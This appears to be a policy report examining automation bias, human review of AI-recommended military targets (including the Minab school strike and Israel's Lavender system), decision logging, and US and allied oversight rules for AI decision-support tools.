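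They also need to keep using it as the tool improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a developer improves the tool from 90 to 95 percent accuracy, and the discerning analyst relaxes until w rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The final accuracy stays at about 95 percent because the analyst's complacency offsets nearly all of the improvement.

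The formula counts every mistake equally, but a commander may reasonably prefer the cautious analyst, even with the good tool, if following wrong advice could lead to a strike on a lorry full of people. A tool also helps less when the analyst makes the same mistakes. If the analyst also misjudged every vehicle that the good tool got wrong, perhaps because of the same camouflage, the trusting analyst would score 89 percent instead of 91.

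### Training

Hawley writes that before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on getting crews certified, and the Army's board criticised it for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. A crew that has only practised standard procedures can fail in an unfamiliar situation, just as the software can. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left their posts before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests that departed from the script. These are one expert's observations and include no error rates, but they draw on more than 35 years of experience with the system.

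The evidence for general AI education is weaker than its popularity suggests. Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies that a short course could make beginners overconfident. In the West Point model, neither AI background nor practice scores made a clear difference to whether people followed wrong advice. Being a cadet was the only factor that clearly predicted fewer mistakes. The study did not identify why, so it gives trainers nothing specific to copy.

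Training with a particular tool on realistic cases is more likely to work, especially if it includes cases the tool gets wrong. Hawley argues that crews should build trust gradually, learning from experience when to rely on a system and when to check it more closely. An exercise can also measure the result. If organisers plant 40 wrong recommendations and a staff follows eight of them, its w is 0.2, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 10 to 35 percent. They can measure r by counting how often correct advice changes a mistaken first answer to the right one. To test for errors of omission, they can suppress the alert for a target they know is there and see whether anyone finds it.

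### Displays and explanations

Training can't make up for a display that leaves out important information. The large displays that the Vincennes's captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. To learn whether the airliner was climbing, someone had to look at a smaller console and compare successive numbers during a gun battle. Crowe recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, and separating crucial information from the rest. Such a display would have shown the captain whether the airliner was climbing, even if the petty officer was wrong.

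In the F/A-18's case, the critical information was the state of the machine. A display that warned "automatic mode: ready will fire" might have stopped the order. The Defense Science Board called for changes to Patriot's software and displays, as well as its training, to give operators more control. Hawley also criticizes automatic mode for leaving operators few points at which they could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

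Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for decision-support systems prompt people to engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations of a recommendation can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, particularly among people who know little about AI.

A tool might explain that a vehicle is a launcher because it has "a long chassis and a row of tubes". A lorry carrying pipes also fits that description, so the explanation sounds convincing but does not help an analyst notice when the tool has mistaken a lorry for a launcher. The tool would be more useful if it showed the analyst the original image beside one from another sensor and stated how often it confuses the two kinds of vehicle in that terrain.

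Analysts could also record their own answer before they see the tool's, just as planners can draft their own plan first. This gives supervisors the data to estimate w and r. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, so we can't tell from them whether doing so improves decisions. It also takes time, so a staff could reserve it for recommendations with serious consequences.

### Independent second checks

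A second human reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong recommendations, and their misses are independent, only 4 percent will get past both.

Several people aboard the Vincennes could have noticed that the airliner was climbing. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that it was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The senior officer's check failed because he relied on the petty officer's word. Crist also noted that Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a different position, leaving a less experienced officer in the old one, which in effect removed a double check.

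The board of the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with failed identification equipment if better communications had shown them the wider air picture. That information came from outside the battery, so the software's mistake would not have affected it, and the crew might have been able to use it as a check.

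After 2003 the Army increased oversight of Patriot's firing decisions. The loss of the F/A-18 shows that an extra approval step can also create a new way to fail. Each person involved has to know what their action will trigger, and a force should rehearse the step with realistic false alarms before relying on it. In a planning staff, the extra step could be to give a second officer the original reports and ask for a separate judgement, without revealing what the software or the first officer recommended.

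### Loss of skill

All of these remedies depend on people who can do at least part of the work themselves. Hawley writes that operators who mostly monitor a machine become slower to notice problems and to take control. Over time they may also lose basic proficiency. Aviation specialists have identified this as a significant problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Frequent simulator sessions help only partly, because the extreme situations in which human skill matters most are hard to rehearse.

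In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff college, extend the concern to commanders' moral judgement. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical wisdom by making decisions, so officers who habitually defer to software will gradually lose it, even if the software's recommendations are better than their own. They do not want officers to reject AI, and add that routinely ignoring a useful tool would be imprudent.

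Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements. It is also unclear how much of an officer's judgement comes from doing the tasks that software takes over. Officers probably lose little when they no longer copy figures between spreadsheets, and may gain time to think, but when they no longer estimate how many people are inside a warehouse, they lose practice at a judgement that could decide whether to strike.

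Supervisors may hardly notice an analyst's loss of skill while the tool works. If the trusting analyst's own accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the final accuracy with the good tool falls only from 91 to 90 percent. If the tool then becomes unavailable, the analyst will be wrong 30 percent of the time instead of 20.

A staff can measure this by working without the tool at regular intervals and comparing the results with earlier ones. This would also help them prepare for network failures, when Army units already have to record supplies by hand. For example, the S-4 could forecast the battalion's fuel use unaided once a month, then compare that forecast with the software's and with the fuel the vehicles actually burned.

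## Human review at high speed

Even skilled officers can catch a mistake only if they have time to look for it and the screen shows information that reveals it. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day, and Pentagon officials say human commanders decided on the strikes. Critics suspect approval becomes a formality at such a pace. Supporters of the software reply that it takes over the slow preparation and leaves people more time to judge.

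### What an approver can check

An officer who must approve a strike on the rocket launcher beside the warehouse can't visit the site. The officer sees on a screen the tool's label, some images and reports, an estimate of civilian harm and a proposed weapon. The times below are invented, but give a rough idea of how long a proper review takes.

The officer first checks the identity of the target by opening the original images and looking for an independent second source, which takes four minutes. The officer then spends two minutes checking the age of the information. What matters is when someone last observed the site, which may differ from the date on the record. If a clerk corrected a spelling mistake yesterday, a ten-year-old description of a building may look new.

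The officer then spends eight minutes on civilians, checking who estimated the number of people in the warehouse and from what evidence. The officer takes another four minutes to consider alternatives, such as striking at night or waiting for the launcher to drive away, and uses the last two of the 20 minutes to record a decision and the reasons for it.

The officer also needs the authority to refuse or delay approval without first proving that the target is wrong. If refusing requires a written justification but approving takes one click, a tired officer will tend to approve.

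More time doesn't help reviewers who lack the evidence to spot a mistake. If an officer sees only a database entry describing a building as a barracks, rereading it won't show whether the building is still one. Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 targets, or 130, rest on outdated entries. Reading the entries carefully would catch none of them. If officers also had current images that exposed four in five of these mistakes, 26 would remain.

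### 13,000 targets in 38 days

According to Harper, Cameron Stanley of CDAO said in September 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House had given a similar total on 8 April. That is an average of about 342 targets a day. Reviewing them would take 114 hours of work a day at 20 minutes per target, or 342 hours at one hour per target.

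US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* cites reports of nearly 2,000 in the first four days. The table shows how many reviewers each pace would require if each spent eight hours a day on reviews.

| Targets in a day | 20 minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average) | 114 hours, 15 reviewers | 342 hours, 43 reviewers |
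| 1,000 (first day) | 333 hours, 42 reviewers | 1,000 hours, 125 reviewers |

A large headquarters could handle these numbers, so the total alone does not prove that the reviews were superficial. Approval is more likely to be the difficulty, because only a few senior people have the authority to give it. One commander approving all 342 targets in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each, while ten commanders sharing the work would have about 21.

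Reviewing targets before the war would reduce the wartime workload. If staff had already fully reviewed 5,000 of the 13,000 targets and needed only five minutes to recheck each one, while the rest still took 20 minutes each, the total review time would fall from 114 hours a day to 81. But a short recheck is safe only if it would reveal that a site had changed.

The 13,000 targets are only those that US forces struck, so the figure leaves out any that reviewers refused. If reviewers refused one in five, they reviewed 16,250 targets, which would take about 143 hours a day at 20 minutes each. Several people may also have to review the same target, which would add more hours.

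What officials count as a target also matters. One review might cover a whole base with 20 targets, and a radar in open desert takes less checking than a command post in a town. The White House total of 13,000 included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, which together make up only about 38 percent of the total.

To settle whether review was superficial, an outsider would need to know how many people could approve a strike and how many hours they worked. The spread of review times matters more than the average, because an average of 20 minutes can include many approvals that took 30 seconds. An outsider would also need to know what share of targets staff had prepared before the war, and when someone last checked each one against new evidence.

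The refusal rate is harder to interpret, because officers who approve 1,000 requests in a row may have excellent analysts or may not be checking the requests.

None of these figures appears to be public. In his introduction to a Carnegie Endowment interview about Maven, Jon Bateman complained that the government will not disclose even basic facts about which systems it uses in war and how well they work.

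### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 people killed, most of them children, but there is still no final count. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile struck the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

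Two official inquiries have examined the strike. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out a stray missile and incidental damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

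The Pentagon's own inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that officials would withhold its findings until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since.

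Without that report, accounts of the cause depend on journalists' sources. Bloomberg reported that US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was operating as a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes further reporting on flaws in the databases, including a missed note that the building was a school. If this is right, the US military had the correct information before the strike, but the people who approved the target either never received it or approved the target despite it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database and its delayed replacement, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked.

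Early suspicion over the Minab school strike fell partly on AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed newly added walls and a separate entrance, and a fair amount of public information indicated that a school was there. Analysts can compare old and new images in great detail, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked them to. Reviewers who saw only outdated information about the site would have had little reason to doubt it.

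There is no public official finding that Maven or a language model chose the school or caused the mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Staff may therefore have processed this target in Maven too, but a platform can pass on a wrong database entry that it did not create.

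The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) puts the responsibility on the institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Crootof recalls a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The first strike came two years before Project Maven began. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, also treats Minab as a failure of intelligence from which the military must learn. This seems the better reading of the evidence so far, although the sources are mostly anonymous and the Pentagon's report could change that assessment.

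Minab is also weaker evidence about hurried approval than it first appears, because the strike came on the first morning of the war and staff had probably chosen the target beforehand, when they had more time. If comparing old and new images takes 30 minutes per site, nine people could have checked 1,000 targets in a week, while checking them all in one day would have taken 63 people.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), again relaying Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. The system now helps analysts find inconsistencies in the intelligence and judge whether a building is civilian. The command also uses more public information and has stricter rules for refreshing planned targets. But Maven can't correct the underlying databases by itself, so the next user may still encounter an old error.

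Automated flags could direct scarce review time to the doubtful cases. If the software flagged 5 percent of 342 targets a day, spending an hour on each flagged target would take staff about 17 hours. If it flagged half of them, staff would need 171 hours and would soon start dismissing flags. One simple way to generate flags is to cross-check targets against an online map, but anyone can mislabel a place on a public map, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic decision.

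The UN mission also concluded that missiles struck Lamerd on the same day, scattering tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility. Nothing published establishes that an AI tool had a part in the strike.

The official link between Maven and particular strikes is firmer for February 2024, when US forces bombed sites in the Middle East after a deadly attack on a base in Jordan. Airwars, which records civilian harm, notes that Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify the targets. DoD later admitted one civilian casualty. The casualty does not show that the software was wrong, because a strike on a correctly identified target can still hurt someone nearby.

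### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegation of superficial review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine +972 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Abraham spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers, some of whom said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

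A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it would not belong there. The 3,700 would not be a count of mistaken strikes, because the list was not a count of people whom Israel attacked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The military thus acknowledged that the tool existed but disputed what it did. It also described what the rules required, while the officers described what they said happened in practice, so both accounts could be true.

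Later reporting put more emphasis on the rules for approving strikes. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, far more than Israel had usually accepted. The report drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said that its forces followed the law. Abraham's sources had also described high limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

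A high limit on the civilian deaths allowed per strike can produce many deaths even if the software is accurate and every review is thorough. An officer might spend an hour confirming that a man is a militant, correctly estimate that 15 civilians are in the building, and approve the strike because the rules allow it.

The limit on civilian deaths also affects how carefully the officer needs to estimate them. If the rules allow none, the officer has to establish that no civilians are in the building. If they allow 20, estimates of 5 and 15 both lead to approval, so there is little reason to find out which is right. Commanders' choices about acceptable harm can therefore make a review superficial even when the reviewers have enough time.

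The military has acknowledged that the tools exist and that the rules changed. The 20-second review time, the 37,000 names and the 10 percent error rate remain allegations by anonymous officers. They deserve to be taken seriously because several people with direct knowledge gave consistent accounts, but no outside investigator has published review times that could confirm them.

### Whether faster preparation leaves time to judge

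ARI, a US policy group, accepts that AI can sort more data than any human team and reduce the mental load on commanders. But it argues that short decision windows and over-reliance on machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. This argument is mostly about supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, so it applies less directly to a building that staff have studied for months.

Either view can be right, depending on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose 60 people each work eight hours a day preparing and reviewing targets, and software cuts preparation from 100 minutes per target to ten.

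| Preparation | Review | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 240 |
| 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 274 |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 960 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,920 |

With the software, this staff could handle 342 targets a day and spend 74 minutes reviewing each one, as supporters hope.

However, the software also makes shortening the review much more tempting. When preparation took 100 minutes, cutting the review from 20 minutes to five raised output by only 14 percent. Once preparation takes ten minutes, the same cut doubles output. A commander under pressure to hit more targets will see review as the main obstacle, even if nobody has become careless.

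A command can resist this pressure by limiting how many requests each approver handles. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each request can review 24 in eight hours. When more requests arrive, the command has to add qualified officers or let some targets wait. It is easy to let a factory wait but not a launcher that is about to fire, so urgent cases need a separate route, with separate records of how often staff use it.

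There is little evidence about which effect is stronger in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after the technology arrived. The software may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that faster preparation leads to more careful decisions.

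### What a later investigator would need

Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for an inquiry into the Minab strike that covers the intelligence, assessments, targeting decisions and precautions, as well as any use of AI at each step. Investigators need a decision log as well as interviews, because an officer who approved dozens of targets that day may not remember a particular one. The log should be made at the time and record what the software produced and what people did with it.

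Several explanations of a strike on a school would look the same from outside. The log has to contain enough to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What the log would need to contain |
|---|---|
| Nobody had updated the database | The date of each change to the entry, who made it and when someone last observed the site |
| A note about the school existed, but reviewers never saw it | A copy of what appeared on each reviewer's screen |
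| A reviewer saw the note and approved the strike anyway | The items the reviewer opened, the time spent and the reasons given |
| Software ranked the site too highly or left the note out of a summary | The model version, instructions, source documents, score and full output |
| The rules allowed the expected harm | The civilian estimate, how staff made it, the limit in force and the alternatives they considered |

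The software's output has to be logged when it is produced, because investigators may be unable to recreate it later. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and DoD has since replaced the one in Maven. The main evidence would also be lost if someone corrected the Minab database entry the day after the strike and the system kept only the latest version.

A useful log also records refusals, requests for more information and overridden warnings. Without these, an investigator can't calculate a refusal rate or learn whether an analyst objected. Reviewers should not be able to edit the entries later, and someone outside the chain of command needs access to them, which GSA's bot custodians lacked.

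The logs would need little storage. At one gigabyte per target, logs for 13,000 targets would equal about 0.02 percent of the data Advana held in 2025. Staff time is a more serious obstacle, so software should record whatever it can automatically and leave people to write only their reasons. DoD does not appear to have said publicly which of these details Maven keeps.

Even a complete log can't show how closely an officer reviewed a request. If a request stayed open for 20 minutes, the officer may have been studying it or talking on the telephone. Comparing the error rates of short and long reviews could also mislead investigators, because officers probably spend longer on difficult targets, which are more likely to be wrong in the first place. It would be fairer to compare similar targets, such as urban buildings that staff had prepared as targets before the war, and check whether those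 with shorter reviews were mistakes more often.

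## Rules, audits and proposals for oversight

DoD's most detailed AI rules apply to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A tool that only recommends a target falls under general principles for AI, while the law of armed conflict binds the people who act on the recommendation. DoD has finished only about half of its plan for applying those principles, and in January 2026 it redefined Responsible AI, its term for the safe, lawful and trustworthy use of AI.

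### The directive on autonomy in weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoD Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They must also show that the weapon works reliably under realistic conditions. Anyone who authorises its use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Most new autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

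If DoD built a drone that could find the rocket launcher beside the warehouse and attack it unaided, the directive would require realistic tests and two rounds of senior approval. Maven needs neither round of approval to find the same launcher, rank it first and propose a rocket battery to attack it, with an officer then approving the strike. Mistaking a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher would kill the same people in both cases.

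Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have neglected decision-support systems because they wrongly assume that a tool that only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact. The software has already ranked the list of targets by the time the officer sees the launcher.

The gap is a little narrower than that, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons whose software identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator and helps set priorities. The directive therefore covers such software inside a missile battery, but probably not in a separate intelligence platform. That boundary is hard to defend when a Maven user can order a strike from the screen that displays the recommendation. DoD could fairly reply that the directive's main purpose is to stop weapons from attacking unintended targets. A bad recommendation causes a different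 kind of accident, in which the officer hits the intended building but is wrong about what it is.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating targeting software itself as a weapon. Its definition would cover any agent, whether in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This wouldn't cover Maven as officials describe it, because a person approves each strike. Elsewhere the paper uses a much broader definition that would cover any agent whose actions can lead to destruction, which could include a program that forecasts ammunition stocks. A workable rule has to fall between these two definitions, for example by covering any tool that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm.

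Other proposals would make smaller changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and proposes tightening them in the next revision. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697*, a bill introduced in June 2026, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

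The 2023 revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026.

President Trump then ordered an update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It gave DoD 90 days to issue the update and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but DoD does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command. It does not mention tools that only make recommendations.

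The memorandum also ordered a general policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within the same 90 days, and that policy may set rules for those tools. The memorandum rescinded its 2024 predecessor, along with guidance that had required extra testing and oversight for high-impact uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new text pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum's effect on decision support depends largely on whether the new policy restores the testing and oversight requirements.

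### Principles, tasks and the 2026 strategy

In February 2020, DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to decision support as well as weapons. For Maven, this means that people remain answerable for its use, developers try to reduce unintended bias, and staff understand the data and methods behind it. DoD must also test the system for defined uses and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. These aims are sensible, but they don't limit how often a model may mistake lorries for launchers or specify who must measure those errors.

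GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes how DoD tried to put the principles into practice. A 2021 memorandum set six priority areas, including governance, and a 2022 implementation plan divided them into 64 tasks. CDAO writes the guidance, while the military services and defence agencies carry out most of the work. Each service and agency appointed a Responsible AI lead, which was one of the first tasks to be finished.

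The 2022 responsible AI plan argued that better assurance would help DoD adopt AI faster, because people hesitate to use tools they don't trust. The West Point experiment gives this some support, since cadets were more willing to take advice from a system described as extensively tested.

The January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed. It calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines and directs DoD to measure how AI affects its missions. According to GAO, it also "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy makes "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models.

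The 2020 principles concern whether a tool works and whether people can trace and control it, while the new definition concerns whether the supplier restricts it. A model with no such restrictions could still leave the workers out of its summary of the warehouse. The strategy did not formally abolish the older principles, and GAO still describes them as part of DoD's approach. But the strategy did direct CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with it.

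There are good reasons to approve tools quickly. A useful tool helps nobody while it spends two years in review, and staff without approved tools may turn to unapproved ones. Measuring effects on missions could also improve oversight, depending on what DoD counts. If it counts only targets processed per hour, a command can improve its score by spending less time reviewing each target. If it also counts wrong targets and missed launchers, errors caused by shorter reviews will lower the score.

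### GAO's October 2026 review

GAO reports that DoD had 378 AI uses in February 2026, including Maven. Officials believed the real total was higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of the ten posts approved for it in 2023. The ten included an AI ethicist. That left one member of staff for every 126 reported uses. The services and agencies are meant to do most of the examining, but this arrangement depends on a central office that can answer their questions and spread good practice.

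Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO restructures. The office reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when it moved under the official in charge of research and engineering. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said that the move lets the office work faster and concentrate on delivering tools. He may well be right about delivery, but the oversight staff can still fall behind as the office launches platforms faster.

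The main forum for coordinating this work, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that, during the gap, four organisations ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

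By April 2026, DoD had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in almost four years. At that pace, it would finish the remaining 29 around the middle of 2029. This estimate is rough because the tasks vary in size, but the staff shortage makes a faster pace unlikely.

GAO also surveyed ten DoD organisations about one AI use each.

| Survey question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Has guidance set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |
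| Has guidance begun to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI priorities? | 4 said none did |

GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the department. The survey also closed in August 2025, so it can't show what the January strategy changed. Even so, three offices don't know whether anyone will monitor a system's outputs. More policy documents won't solve that problem, because someone has to notice when a model's accuracy falls.

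Two of the written answers are directly relevant to decision support. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, which are used for much of the most sensitive intelligence work. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email, and both remain open. The charter should cost almost nothing, but the agreement on staffing means less because officials had already said they were unlikely to hire. DoD has also been slow to act on earlier advice. GAO previously asked CDAO for a timeline to define and identify DoD's AI workforce, and by September 2025 it had received no update beyond an August 2024 plan. GAO now suggests that Congress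 consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration.

### The assessment team required by Congress

GAO reviewed offices, guidance and plans but did not test whether any tool gives correct answers. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act addresses that problem more directly by requiring a team from several parts of DoD to assess and oversee AI models. The act called for DoD to form the team by June 2026 and develop a standard assessment framework by June 2027.

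It is unclear whether the team is on schedule. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing before the framework existed, want DoD to pay in the meantime for more testing of any AI that contributes to decisions to use force. That seems right, since Maven has already been used in a war. The June memorandum's order for standard test methods is separate from the team's work. If the two produce different standards, a supplier could advertise whichever result looks better.

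The framework should report results separately for each of Maven's functions, because an officer reading a summary about the warehouse learns little from an average that includes computer vision results.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack regardless of what software the staff used. Many of its rules on attacks appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

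Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. US policy separately requires lawyers to review weapons that DoD intends to acquire. A program that ranks targets doesn't injure anyone itself, so a lawyer can argue that it is equipment rather than a weapon. But if a command builds its targeting around the program, it has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. States disagree about whether such programs require review, and many decision-support tools may never get one.

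The rules on precautions are clearer. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and they may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. These duties belong to people, so a commander can use software to help meet them, but the software's approval does not replace the commander's own decision.

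"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better tools can make the duty more demanding. When comparing old and new satellite images took an analyst a day, a commander with hundreds of targets might reasonably have skipped it for some. If software can do it in a minute, approving a ten-year-old database entry without that check becomes hard to justify. Such a comparison might have revealed the school at Minab.

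Lawyers usually judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. Suppose five reports describe a warehouse, only one mentions workers there, and a language model leaves that report out of its summary. An officer relying on the summary approves a strike in good faith, and eleven workers die. The missing report was in the system, and reading all five would have taken a few minutes. If the officer knew that such summaries often omit things, and had the time, a reasonable commander would have opened the reports. If the command had tested the summaries and found almost no serious omissions, relying on one would be easier to defend, particularly in an emergency.

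Measured error rates therefore matter legally as well as technically, because without them neither the officer nor a court can judge how much checking is reasonable. An organisation can also fail even when everyone in it acts reasonably. The analyst trusted the database, the commander trusted the analyst, and nobody was responsible for updating the entry. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime, but the victims may have nowhere practical to bring a claim.

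### Declarations and allied policy

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. It explicitly covers decision-support systems, as well as finance, payroll and accounting. Endorsing states say that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that developers should test systems for well-defined purposes, and that training should help users avoid automation bias. They also support legal reviews and the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

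UN talks in Geneva have gone on for more than a decade without producing binding rules. They mostly concern weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and the Congressional Research Service notes that states don't share a definition of such weapons. A treaty on them might not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution affirming that international law applies throughout the life of AI systems in the military domain. The Assembly asked for states' views but created no new duties for decision support.

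NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, resemble the American ones and apply to AI in general. They include lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability, but each ally decides how to put them into practice. Britain's internal rules go further. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and requires parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for Responsible AI. Someone above the users of a British intelligence tool must therefore answer for how the ministry manages it. The directive binds the ministry's own staff, and outsiders can't readily check how well they comply.

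### A named accountable person

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose amending Directive 3000.09 so that one specific person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. This addresses the problem of shared responsibility, in which the database manager, the analyst, the developer and the approving officer can each blame someone else.

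If each strike had an accountable person's name attached to it, an investigator would know where to start. Officials can answer that the chain of command already does this, since the White House memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level, but "every level" may include a dozen people. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum relies on the chain of command instead of outside regulators.

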